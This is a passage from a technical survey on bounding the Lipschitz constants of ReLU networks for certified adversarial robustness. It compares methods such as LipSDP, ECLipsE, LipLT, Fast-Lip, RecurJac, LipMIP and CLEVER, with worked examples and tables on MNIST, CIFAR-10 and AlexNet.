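| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
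| 50 | no result in 15 minutes | 0.670 (82 s) | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | no result in 15 minutes | 0.557 (157 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

The savings in time are large, but the bounds improve little. Even at 100 layers, ECLipsE's bound is only 1.8 times smaller than the product. If the factor of 2.83 per layer for wide random networks also holds roughly at a width of 80, the product for 100 layers exceeds typical slopes by more than forty orders of magnitude, and a factor of 1.8 closes very little of that gap. Some of the gap may reflect a true difference between the steepest and typical slopes, since the steepest slope of these networks is unknown.

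The improvement is even smaller for wider networks. With 50 layers, ECLipsE's bound is 0.38 times the product bound at 20 units per layer, 0.72 times at 100 and 0.77 times at 200. At 300 units, ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000 units, but its bound was 0.91 times the product bound.

The formula behind ECLipsE-Fast also limits how much it can improve on the product bound. Its multiplier gives no direction more than twice the weight it gives the most stretched direction. These weights apply to squared lengths, so each activation layer can lower the bound by a factor of at most √2. The ten-layer dense network whose product bound is about 1,100 times too large has nine activation layers, so ECLipsE-Fast could lower its bound by a factor of at most 23.

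Other experiments show far larger gaps. Kuang and colleagues cite an excess of more than 10^20 from the 2019 LipSDP paper, so the gain must vary greatly between sets of networks.

Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison includes CPLip, an earlier method whose running time grows very rapidly with depth. In all 18 cases where CPLip finished, at depths from 2 to 20 layers, its bound is almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's. This makes CPLip look like the most accurate method on small networks, but such a constant ratio suggests a scaling error more than a tighter bound.

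### Splitting ReLU into two parts

LipLT, a method by Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, needs nothing more than matrix norms. It rewrites ReLU as

ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2.

The first part is linear, and the second has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. Control theorists call this step a loop transformation. For a network with two weight matrices, it gives the bound

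½ · ‖W_2 W_1‖ + ½ · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

The first term is half the norm of the two matrices multiplied together, and the second is half the product bound. The first is smaller than the second if the layers are misaligned and is never larger, so LipLT never gives more than the product bound. In the example with product bound 9.49 and true constant 4.24, it gives 6.86.

With more layers, the bound is an average over all the ways of grouping neighbouring matrices. For three matrices it is

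¼ · (‖W_3 W_2 W_1‖ + ‖W_3 W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ · ‖W_2 W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖).

The number of groupings doubles with every layer, but a recursion avoids listing them. It needs only the norm of each run of neighbouring matrices, which for eight layers means 36 norms instead of 8. Fazlyab and colleagues calculate many of these norms in parallel on a graphics processor, so the running time grows with depth at the same rate as for the product bound. They describe LipLT as less accurate than LipSDP but usable on much larger models.

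The improvement was measured on convolutional networks trained with the paper's own method, which penalises the LipLT bound. The table shows the bound on each network's Lipschitz constant multiplied by √2, the product used in the margin certificate. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data set | Product | LipLT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 140 | 23 | 6.0-fold |
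| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057 | 60 | 34-fold |

LipLT helps further when combined with the sharper certificate, which bounds each difference of logits directly. On CIFAR-10, the average bound for a pair of classes falls from 94 with the product bound to 11 with LipLT, so certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a logit lead of 1.6 over the rival class instead of 13. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the product bound certifies barely 1% of the test images for a network trained this way. Fazlyab and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63.4% for this setting with LipLT.

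These reductions probably overstate what LipLT achieves on ordinary networks, because the training favoured weights with a small LipLT bound. Fazlyab and colleagues list 0.0% certified accuracy for ordinarily trained networks on all three data sets. Some of their baseline figures come from earlier papers, so that result may have been computed with a looser bound than LipLT.

### Rescaling the hidden units

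A cheaper improvement keeps the product bound and changes the weights. Since rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network alters the product but not the function, one can search for the scales that make the product smallest. For three weight matrices and positive diagonal matrices D_1 and D_2, the problem is to minimise

‖D_1 W_1‖ · ‖D_2 W_2 D_1⁻¹‖ · ‖W_3 D_2⁻¹‖.

Kuang and colleagues used a standard quasi-Newton optimiser, which follows the gradient and estimates the curvature, to find the 200 scales for their MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table also gives the margin each bound would require at the two usual MNIST radii.

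| Bound | Value | Computing time | Margin for radius 0.3 | Margin for radius 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 26.78 | not reported | 11.4 | 60 |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s | 9.3 | 49 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | 7.6 | 40 |

Rescaling achieves 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. They add that the gap between rescaling and the semidefinite methods almost disappears in other cases, such as when the network is trained with an adaptive optimiser.

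At radius 0.3, the modest gain can decide whether an image is certified. For example, an image with a margin of 10 fails with the original product but passes after rescaling. At radius 1.58, even ECLipsE requires a margin of 40, which corresponds to a softmax probability of about 4 × 10^-18 for the runner-up. Long before the margin reaches 40, widening it further barely reduces the ordinary training loss.

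The required margins may be higher still, because Kuang and colleagues state that the inputs were normalised. If this means the inputs were divided, as is usual, by the standard deviation of the MNIST pixels, about 0.31, then a radius on the 0-1 scale is 3.2 times as long on the normalised scale. The three margins for radius 1.58 would be about 194, 159 and 130.

The gain from rescaling a badly scaled network has no upper limit. LipSDP-Neuron's bound does not depend on the scales, so uneven scales do not loosen it. They can loosen LipSDP-Layer's bound, because a single multiplier per layer cannot compensate for differences between units. Rescaling therefore makes sense before computing the product bound or applying LipSDP-Layer or ECLipsE-Fast.

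### What remains unaffordable on large networks

The most accurate methods are infeasible for a network the size of AlexNet. Xu and Sivaranjani can apply ECLipsE to a convolution only by writing it out as a dense layer. AlexNet's first convolution has 290,400 outputs, so a single matrix M_k for that layer would have 84 billion entries and take about 675 gigabytes in double precision. ECLipsE would also have to solve a semidefinite programme of that size, and it already failed to finish on dense layers with a width of 300.

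LipLT could in principle handle AlexNet's convolutions, because power iteration can find the norm of a run of layers without writing out any matrix. But one of the terms LipLT averages is the product itself, so the average cannot fall below the product divided by the number of terms, which is 128 for AlexNet's eight weight layers. At best, LipLT would reduce Szegedy and colleagues' product of 790,000 to about 6,200. At a margin of 10, the certified radius would then be 0.0011, equivalent to changing one pixel value by 0.29 of a grey level if the inputs run from 0 to 1. AlexNet's overlapping pooling layers would make the result worse.

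SeqLip, LipSDP, ECLipsE and LipLT all ignore the biases, so for dense networks none of them can give a valid bound below G, even with more computing power.

Recently, ul Abdeen and colleagues used the loop transformation to make the LipSDP condition convex in a transformed set of weights, so that it can guide training. The computation required still grows with the cube of the number of units. For larger networks, they instead use a separate condition for each layer and impose it only on random low-dimensional subspaces. A condition that holds on a subspace can fail elsewhere, so certifying the finished network requires checking the full matrices. Kuang and colleagues also point to two methods from 2026. Xu and Sivaranjani extend ECLipsE to local constants, and Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler combine semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm to remove some of the looseness that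 semidefinite programming leaves on its own.

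## Would the exact global constant be enough, or is a local one needed?

Knowing the exact global Lipschitz constant would recover only part of the certified radius lost by using the product bound. The product overstates the global constant, but the global constant also overstates the slope near most inputs, because it covers every possible input, including many that resemble no data.

The MNIST networks that Scaman and Virmaux trained suggest how much the exact global constant could help. To certify an l2 radius of 0.3, the product bound requires a margin of 74 with four layers and 1.9 million with ten. The steepest slopes found in these networks, 25.5 and 107.8, are lower bounds on the exact constants, which would therefore require margins of at least 11 and 46. In the ten-layer network, the looseness of the product bound may account for nearly all of the required margin, but ordinary training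 is still unlikely to produce a margin of even 46.

A small network shows the two losses separately. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, use a three-layer example with a global bound of 9√3, or 15.6. The following network has the same bound. It has three inputs, two hidden layers of three ReLU units, no biases, and one output, which is the difference between two logits. Both hidden weight matrices are diagonal with entries 3, 1 and 1, and the output weights are (1, 1, 1). The norms are 3, 3 and √3, and the network computes

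9 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₃).

The network is steepest where all three inputs are positive. The gradient there is (9, 1, 1), so the exact global constant is 9.11. At the input (−1, 1, 1), the output is 2 and the gates for x₁ are closed, so the gradient is (0, 1, 1), with length 1.41. It stays the same within a distance of 1, because x₁ has to rise by 1 before its gates open.

| Constant | Value | Certified radius |
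|---|---|---|
| Product | 15.6 | 0.13 |
| Exact global | 9.11 | 0.22 |
| Exact local, within distance 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The local constant would give a radius of 2 / 1.41 = 1.41, but it holds only up to distance 1, so it certifies a radius of only 1. The output reaches zero at distance 1.41, where x₂ and x₃ are both 0. At this input, the local constant recovers most of the missing radius, while the exact global constant recovers little of it.

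### Choosing the neighbourhood

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this idea into a guarantee for individual inputs. Let c be the predicted class at x, and let L_j(R) be the greatest length of the gradient of f_c − f_j anywhere within distance R of x. The prediction cannot change within the distance

max over R of min( R, min over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R) ).

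A larger R allows the certificate to cover larger perturbations but usually raises L_j(R), because the ball then includes more regions where the network is steep. A binary search finds the R that best balances the two effects. The gradient's length is its l2 norm for l2 perturbations and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for l-infinity perturbations.

The gain is largest for classifiers like the earlier one-input example, which has a steep band around 0. At x = 1, its exact global constant certifies a radius of only 0.001. The slope is 0 within 0.999 of that point, so the local constant certifies a radius of 0.999, almost the true radius of 1. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier has roughly this shape, with large flat regions and sharp transitions between classes. The global constant of such a classifier would measure only how steep the transitions are.

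Applying the theorem requires an upper bound on L_j(R). Hein and Andriushchenko derive one for networks with a single hidden layer, using softplus instead of ReLU so that the gradient exists everywhere:

1. The squared length of the gradient is a sum over pairs of hidden units. Each term multiplies a fixed number, which depends only on the weights, by the slopes of the two units.
2. If u is a unit's weight vector, the unit's input changes by at most R · ‖u‖ within the ball. This gives a smallest and a largest possible slope for the unit.
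3. The bound uses the largest slopes in the positive terms and the smallest slopes in the negative ones.

The same technique works for deeper networks in principle, but it has to follow almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows quickly. The experiments therefore use one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They compare the local certificate with the sharper version of the global product certificate, which multiplies the norm of the first layer by the length of the difference between two output rows. The table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local radius.

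| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regularisation | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which the same paper introduces, penalises differences between the logits' gradients at the training images. On MNIST, it widens the gap between the two certificates considerably, probably because the penalty flattens the network near the data but has little effect on its slope elsewhere.

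Hein and Andriushchenko conclude that global constants must be too coarse for deep networks if they already lose a factor of up to eight with one hidden layer. But their global certificate uses a product of two norms instead of the exact global constant. Some of the factor of eight may therefore come from misalignment between the layers rather than from using a global constant, and the experiment doesn't separate the two losses.

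Local bounds can be very loose too. Hein and Andriushchenko also certified kernel classifiers, which compare an input with each training image. With cross-Lipschitz regularisation, the average certified radius on MNIST was 0.045, while the attack needed an average distance of 3.12, about 70 times as far. They attribute the gap mostly to their bound, which assumes the worst case separately for each term in a long sum.

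### Finding the gates that cannot change

Local methods for deeper ReLU networks start by computing a range for each unit's input over the ball. If the range is entirely negative, the gate is 0 throughout the ball, and if it is entirely positive, the gate is 1. The remaining gates are undecided, and a smaller ball leaves fewer of them.

Huang and colleagues apply this to the product of norms. A unit that stays inactive over the whole ball passes on no change, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows and columns never increases a norm. In the three-layer example, this removes both hidden units that depend on x₁, leaving norms of 1, 1 and √2. Their product is 1.41, the exact local constant.

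Fast-Lip uses the ranges to bound each entry of the Jacobian instead. With one hidden layer, an entry is a sum of one term per unit, and each term counts only if the unit's gate is open. Suppose the terms are 3, 5, 2 and −4. If the gate for 3 is always open, the gate for 5 is always closed, and the other two are undecided, the entry lies between 3 − 4 = −1 and 3 + 2 = 5. If all four gates were undecided, it could reach 10.

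In deeper networks, Fast-Lip passes these intervals from layer to layer and assumes the worst combination each time. The same gate may then count as open in one entry and closed in another, and the errors build up. Zhang and colleagues found that Fast-Lip gives useful certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers.

Their algorithm, RecurJac, removes some of this uncertainty. If the interval for the output's slope with respect to a hidden unit is entirely positive or entirely negative, it is clear which gate value makes a given Jacobian entry largest. RecurJac fixes the gate at that value, merges the layers on either side, and repeats the procedure on the resulting shallower network. For a network with H layers, this takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. On the ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, one bound took 10.5 seconds with RecurJac and 2.4 seconds with Fast-Lip.

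Zhang and colleagues also extend the certified radius by using several balls around the same centre. The smaller balls have smaller constants, so the total change up to distance R is at most the integral of the local constant from 0 to R. If the constant rises evenly from 10 to 30, the integral gives a bound of 20 · R, while the constant of the largest ball alone gives 30 · R.

### Exact constants for small networks

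Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, calculate the exact constant over a bounded region. Their method, LipMIP, writes the problem as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, in this case the gates, which are each 0 or 1. One set of constraints describes the network's forward pass and sets each gate according to the sign of its unit's input. Another describes the backward pass, which computes the gradient from the gates. The solver searches for the input with the largest gradient.

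LipMIP requires all the gates to belong to the same input, so it excludes combinations that can never occur together. It also accounts for how all the layers align. Together, these remove both sources of looseness in the product bound. The running time grows exponentially in the worst case, but a solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound.

The calculation has to handle points where the input to a ReLU is exactly zero, because automatic differentiation can give a wrong slope there. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this problem affects only a measure-zero set of networks, so randomly chosen weights avoid it with probability 1.

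LipMIP can be used to measure the errors of other methods. One set of networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished the digits 1 and 7, with constants computed over l-infinity balls of size 0.1. Another set had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, and was trained on synthetic data, with constants computed over the unit cube. The table shows the ratio of each method's value to the exact constant, converted from the reported average errors.

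| Method | Type of result | MNIST, small ball | Synthetic, unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at random points | lower bound | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| CLEVER | estimate | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| LipMIP | exact | 1 | 1 |
| LipMIP with fractional gates | upper bound | 1.39 | 4.62 |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 1.63 | 4.88 |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| SeqLip | estimate | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Product | upper bound | 3.13 | 10.97 |

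The product row uses spectral norms and includes the conversion factor between norms. On the MNIST networks, the product bound is only 3.1 times the exact local constant, and this factor includes the product's looseness, the norm conversion and the gap between the global and local constants. The result shows that the bound can be fairly close to the exact local constant for small networks, but it does not carry over to larger classifiers because these networks are tiny and the task is easy.

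The ranking of Fast-Lip and LipSDP reverses between the two columns. On small balls, Fast-Lip can fix many gates and gives a tighter bound than LipSDP, which bounds the global constant. Over the whole cube, Fast-Lip can fix few gates, and LipSDP gives the tighter bound because it treats all the layers together. Whether a local method beats a careful global one therefore depends on how many gates can be fixed in the neighbourhood.

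The exact calculation took 69 seconds on average for the MNIST networks, with large variation, while Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect LipMIP to scale to large image classifiers. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network's description, if the exponential time hypothesis holds (a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time). The result covers the l1 and l-infinity norms and, like NP-hardness, concerns only the worst case.

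Jordan and Dimakis also used exact values to track the constant during training. On a synthetic task, it grew, and so did the errors of the approximate methods. Penalising the squared weights led to a larger constant than using no penalty, while adversarial training kept it smallest. This is one small experiment, but it illustrates how a penalty on weights can fail to control the constant.

Semidefinite programming falls between fast bounds and exact calculation. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use it to compute an upper bound on the local constant, and they give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Because the programmes become intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, the researchers first construct a smaller network that gives identical outputs near the chosen input. They can do so because units that stay inactive near that input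 can be deleted, and units that stay active there act as linear functions.

### Why CLEVER is not a certificate

The table lists CLEVER as an estimate because CLEVER measures slopes only at sampled points. Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It draws batches of random points from a ball around the input, computes the length of the gradient at each point, and records the largest length in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, a statistical model of maxima, to these values and uses the upper end of that distribution as the local Lipschitz constant.

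No finite sample can exclude a steep region between the sampled points. In the earlier one-input classifier, the narrow band is 0.002 wide and the ball of radius 1.5 around x = 1 is 3 wide, so each point sampled from the ball has a 1 in 1,500 chance of landing in the band. A thousand points all miss it about half the time. Every sampled slope is then 0, and the resulting radius is the full 1.5, although the prediction changes at distance 1.

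CLEVER's measured errors go in both directions. Its estimates were 28% too high on average for the synthetic networks, which would only make a radius smaller than necessary. They were 37% too low for the MNIST networks, which would make the claimed radius about 1.6 times as large as the exact constant justifies. A user cannot tell whether an estimate is too high or too low without the exact value. Zhang and colleagues expect sampling to underestimate the constant in most cases, especially when the input has many dimensions.

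### Local bounds on AlexNet and VGG-16

Most of these methods are too slow for AlexNet. Avant and Morgansen accept a looser bound so that they can compute it at this scale. They derive local constants for the parts of a network, including max-pooling layers, and combine them into a bound for the whole network. Their bound is tighter than the global product because they track which values are zero at each layer, and because they treat a linear layer and the ReLU after it as one function instead of multiplying two separate constants.

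A single unit shows why it helps to treat the two together. Suppose it computes ReLU(10x − 2) and the original input is x = 0. The linear part has slope 10 and ReLU has constant 1, so the product is 10. But the output stays at 0 until x exceeds 0.2. A change of 0.3 raises the output from 0 to 1, which is about 3.3 times the size of the change, and for changes up to 0.2 this factor is 0. A certificate for one image only has to bound the effect of changes from that image, so it can use these smaller factors.

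Avant and Morgansen's method can handle networks as large as AlexNet and VGG-16, and they report local bounds that are tighter than the global ones. The method still combines separate constants for successive layers, so it can remove only part of the loss from misalignment. For AlexNet, the product-based radius is 1/440 of a grey level, so even a hundredfold improvement would leave the certificate below one grey level in a single pixel value. A local bound is therefore unlikely to certify an ordinary network of this size at the usual test radii unless it also accounts for how the layers align.

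### What a global constant can certify on another network

These comparisons take the network as given. The answer is different if one can choose the network. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove in "Globally-Robust Neural Networks" that, on any finite dataset, global constants can achieve the best certified accuracy that local constants allow.

The theorem concerns a classifier f with two classes that predicts according to the sign of f(x). Let K(x) be its local constant within distance ε of x, and let S be a finite set of points with

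|f(x)| > ε · K(x)

at every point, so that the local constant certifies radius ε throughout S. Then some function g makes the same predictions on S and has a global constant K_g with |g(x)| > ε · K_g at every point of S. The global constant of g certifies every point that the local constants of f certify. The proof needs only distances:

1. Within distance ε of a point x in S, f changes by at most ε · K(x). This is less than |f(x)|, so f keeps its sign throughout the ball.
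2. The balls around two points with opposite predictions therefore cannot overlap, and their centres lie more than 2ε apart.
3. Let g(x) be half the difference between the distance to the nearest negative point of S and the distance to the nearest positive point. Neither distance can change by more than x moves, so g has a global constant of at most 1.
4. At a positive point, the distance to the nearest positive point is 0 and the distance to the nearest negative one exceeds 2ε, so g(x) > ε. At a negative point, g(x) < −ε for the same reason.

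If all the predictions agree, a constant function is enough. With more than two classes, the same argument works if each logit is the negative distance to the nearest point of that class.

For the one-input classifier with points at −1 and 1, this construction gives g(x) = x between the two points. This function makes the same predictions as the steep classifier, but its global constant is 1 instead of 1,000, and it certifies every radius below 1.

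The theorem constructs a new function g from the points in S, but f keeps its large global constant, so the certificate for f does not improve. A local bound can therefore still help a great deal in certifying an existing network. The theorem also does not establish whether training can find a function like g, how large a network it would need, or how well it would classify new images. Finally, the theorem uses the exact constant of g, and the layer-wise product for a network that computes g may be much larger.

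A global bound takes one calculation for the whole network, while a local bound needs a new one for each image. This makes global bounds attractive for networks trained with certification in mind, if using them does not reduce certified accuracy in principle. Leino and colleagues therefore build the layer-wise product into training, a method they call GloRo.

Huang and colleagues tested whether local bounds still help in that setting. They trained with their local product and replaced ReLU with a version that stops rising above a learned threshold, so a unit's output can be constant for high inputs as well as low ones. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rose to 60.7%, from 58.4% for GloRo. This shows that training with the global product had not reached the best achievable result. The gain is much smaller than the differences on ordinary networks, as expected if training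 can remove most of the steep regions away from the data. Some of the gain may also come from the new activation function.

### Can a classifier with a small constant fit the data?

The theorem starts from points that some network already certifies, whereas *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) starts from the data. It shows that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier with Lipschitz constant 1/r near the data that stays correct under every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier is similar to g, with scores based on the distance to each class divided by r.

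Yang and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are. In the l-infinity norm, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.74 on MNIST and by 0.21 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 figure is about 54 grey levels, while an attack budget of 8 grey levels requires a separation of only 16. The training images are therefore far enough apart to allow a robust classifier with a small constant. They conclude that poor robustness or accuracy in practice comes from training methods and generalisation, not from the data. However, unseen images from different classes could be closer together than those in the training set.

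A function based on distances to the training images has to store them all. For n images with d values each, this takes n · d numbers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) show in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a count of this order is unavoidable under certain conditions. If a model with p parameters fits noisy training labels more closely than the noise level, its global Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

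√(n · d / p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. A model can fit n labels with roughly n parameters, but its constant is then of order √d. To keep the constant bounded as the data grow, it needs about n · d parameters. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n · d is about 154 million, and a model with a hundredth as many parameters would have a lower bound ten times as high.

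These numbers are only a rough guide. The law assumes inputs of length about 1, weights of limited size, and a distribution on which smooth functions rarely differ much from their average. Real images vary in far fewer than d independent ways, which would reduce the number of parameters required. The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in the labels, so a classifier that does not reproduce the wrong labels in its training set can have a smaller constant with fewer parameters.

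## What does an ordinary ReLU network lose when the product is kept small?

A ReLU network with a small product loses some of its ability to change slope. The product counts both sides of a change in slope as if they could be active at once, so limiting it forces a tradeoff between steep slopes and frequent changes of slope. On MNIST this need not reduce ordinary accuracy, but it limits the margins and therefore the certified radius.

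### Ways to limit the layer norms

The simplest way to avoid a large product is to keep each layer's norm small during training. Methods for doing this differ in whether they guarantee an upper bound on the product, and most were invented for other purposes. Whatever the training method, one can compute the finished network's layer norms and use their product in a certificate.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound, hoping to improve accuracy on new data, but did not test the idea. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) implemented it for the same reason, penalising the layers' spectral norms, which they estimate by power iteration during training. A penalty discourages large norms but does not guarantee an upper limit on them.

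Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, push every singular value of a weight matrix towards 1. After each training step, the method replaces W with

(1 + β) · W − β · W WᵀW.

This update turns a singular value σ into σ · (1 + β − βσ²), so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. The change is slow because β is usually small. With β = 0.0003, a singular value of 2 takes about 6,000 updates to reach 1.01, even if the training steps never push it back up. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, found that the weights can still be far from the target when training stops early. Huang and colleagues describe the Lipschitz constants of these networks as exactly 1, but training does not always reach that target. Cisse and colleagues used the method to improve measured robustness against existing attacks, not to certify it.

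Projection does guarantee an upper limit on the product. In *MaxGain*, Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018) review their earlier method, which checks each layer's norm after every update and reduces it to a chosen value c if it is larger. With K layers, the product of the linear layers' norms is then at most c^K. The check is exact for the l-infinity norm but relies on an estimate from power iteration for the spectral norm. Gouk and colleagues used projection to reduce overfitting and found it about as effective as two standard techniques, dropout and batch normalisation.

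MaxGain provides no certificate because it replaces the norm with the largest ratio ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖ in the current batch of training data. This ratio cannot exceed the norm, so the true norm may lie far above the ceiling. Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its estimated spectral norm, has a similar weakness in convolutions. Its shortcut for convolutions uses the reshaped kernel, so a layer with 3-by-3 kernels can still have a norm of up to 3. Gouk and colleagues note that the method's inventors gave no evidence that this shortcut limits the true norm.

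### Why limiting an overestimate costs margin

Suppose that two images of different classes lie 2r apart, and let g be the difference between the logits of those classes. If g has Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most 2rL between the images. At least one of them therefore has a margin of at most rL. A certificate based on a product bound K for g divides this margin by K, so it reaches a radius of at most

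r · L / K = r / looseness.

Lowering K does not help if L, and with it the margins, falls in proportion. Training has to reduce the looseness as well.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, measured how far each image is from the nearest image of another class. For 95% of images, the l2 distance is at least 4.06 on MNIST and 4.58 on CIFAR-10. For a pair at exactly this distance, the formula limits the looseness that still allows a certificate for both images:

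| Data set | l2 radius | Largest looseness allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 16 |

The larger MNIST radius therefore requires a nearly exact product, while the CIFAR-10 radius allows a looser one. Huang and colleagues argue that training against a loose global bound regularises a network too strongly and reduces its capacity, and that this explains why such networks are much less accurate on unaltered images.

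### The absolute value

The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. In the l-infinity norm, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so the product is again 2. The true slope never exceeds 1 because only one unit is active at a time.

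If a training method limits the product to 1, the network has to halve its output to ½ · |x|. Its true Lipschitz constant is then half the allowed value, and every margin that depends on this fold is half as large.

Other weights might conceivably avoid the problem. Huster and colleagues prove that none do in the l-infinity norm, at any width or depth. They follow the network's output along a straight line through the input space and define its intrinsic variability as the total change in slope along the line, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends. For |x| this is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The proof follows this quantity through the network:

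1. Along a line with l-infinity speed 1, each input value has a constant slope of size at most 1. Its variability is at most 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The variability of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the parts' variabilities, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A linear layer therefore multiplies the largest variability by at most its largest row sum, which is its l-infinity norm.
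3. ReLU never increases variability. It replaces the slope with 0 wherever the function is negative. If the function dips below zero and comes back, its slope has to change from negative to positive anyway, and stopping at 0 on the way adds nothing.
4. The variability of the whole network is therefore at most twice the product.

A network that computes |x| must have a product of at least 2. If the product is 1, a network of any size that approximates |x| between −1 and 1 has a maximum error of at least 0.25. For comparison, the constant function ½ has a maximum error of 0.5 on that interval.

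The more a function bends, the larger the product it needs. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and m turns has a variability of 2m + 2, so a network that computes it has a product of at least m + 1, although the zigzag's true Lipschitz constant is 1. Because sin(x) has infinitely many turns, no finite product is enough to approximate it arbitrarily closely over the whole real line.

This limits the certified radius of a two-class classifier. Suppose p points of alternating classes lie on a line, each 2r from the next in the l-infinity norm. A zigzag classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 is robust at every point up to radius r. For any ReLU network, the product bound can certify all p points only up to a radius of at most r / (p − 1), which is r / 9 for ten points. Real images need not alternate along a line, so this argument gives no figure for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

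### Depth helps in the l2 norm

The limit described by Huster and colleagues does not apply to spectral norms. A deep network can compute |x| with a spectral-norm product below 2, at least on a bounded range such as −1 to 1. Huster and colleagues say the limit does apply, because a matrix's spectral norm is at most its l-infinity norm, but this inequality is false in general. For example, a column with entries 1 and 1 has l-infinity norm 1 but spectral norm 1.41.

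The network folds the range in small steps, like a strip of paper:

1. The first layer places the range as a straight line in a plane, using a unit vector as its weights.
2. Each hidden layer rotates the plane and lets one ReLU cut off a coordinate on one side of x = 0. This turns that half of the line by an angle θ and shortens it by a factor of cos θ. A large bias keeps the other unit active.
3. With N hidden layers and θ = 180°/N, half of the layers turn the left side and half turn the right side. At the end, the two sides lie on top of each other.
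4. The output layer measures the distance from the crease.

Every matrix has norm 1, and the output is (cos θ)^(N/2) · |x|. Scaling this up to |x| gives a product of 1 / (cos θ)^(N/2):

| Hidden layers | Product for \|x\| |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

Many small turns lose less length in total than a few large ones, so the product approaches the true Lipschitz constant as the turns get smaller. But for a single bend, it takes 20 layers to bring the product within 13% above the true constant, and this construction never removes the excess entirely.

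Anil and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can remove it. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The proof starts at the output:

1. The gradient is the product of the weight matrices and the ReLU gates. None of these factors can lengthen a vector, so a gradient of length 1 means that none of them shortens it either.
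2. Let w be the weights of the last layer. Its squared length is at most 1, and closed gates remove the part that belongs to inactive units. For nothing to be lost, every unit with a non-zero weight in w must be active at almost every input.
3. A unit that is always active acts as a linear function, so the last two weight matrices merge into one.
4. The same argument applies to the merged matrix and the layer before it, and so on back to the input.

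The theorem covers every activation function that acts on one value at a time, never decreases and has slope at most 1, including tanh and a suitably scaled sigmoid. It rules out computing |x| exactly, but not approximating it. By Step 2, if the gradient of one output has length 0.8 at some input, closed units can hold at most 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared length of w there. This limit falls to zero as the gradient's length approaches 1.

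### What trained networks give up

Anil and colleagues measured how much of the allowed slope trained networks use. Their test has a known best answer. One set of points sits at the origin and the other lies on a sphere of radius 1, and a network with constant at most 1 must make the difference between its average outputs on the two sets as large as possible. The best possible score is 1, which a cone achieves. ReLU networks scored about half of that:

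| Input dimensions | 3 layers | 7 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
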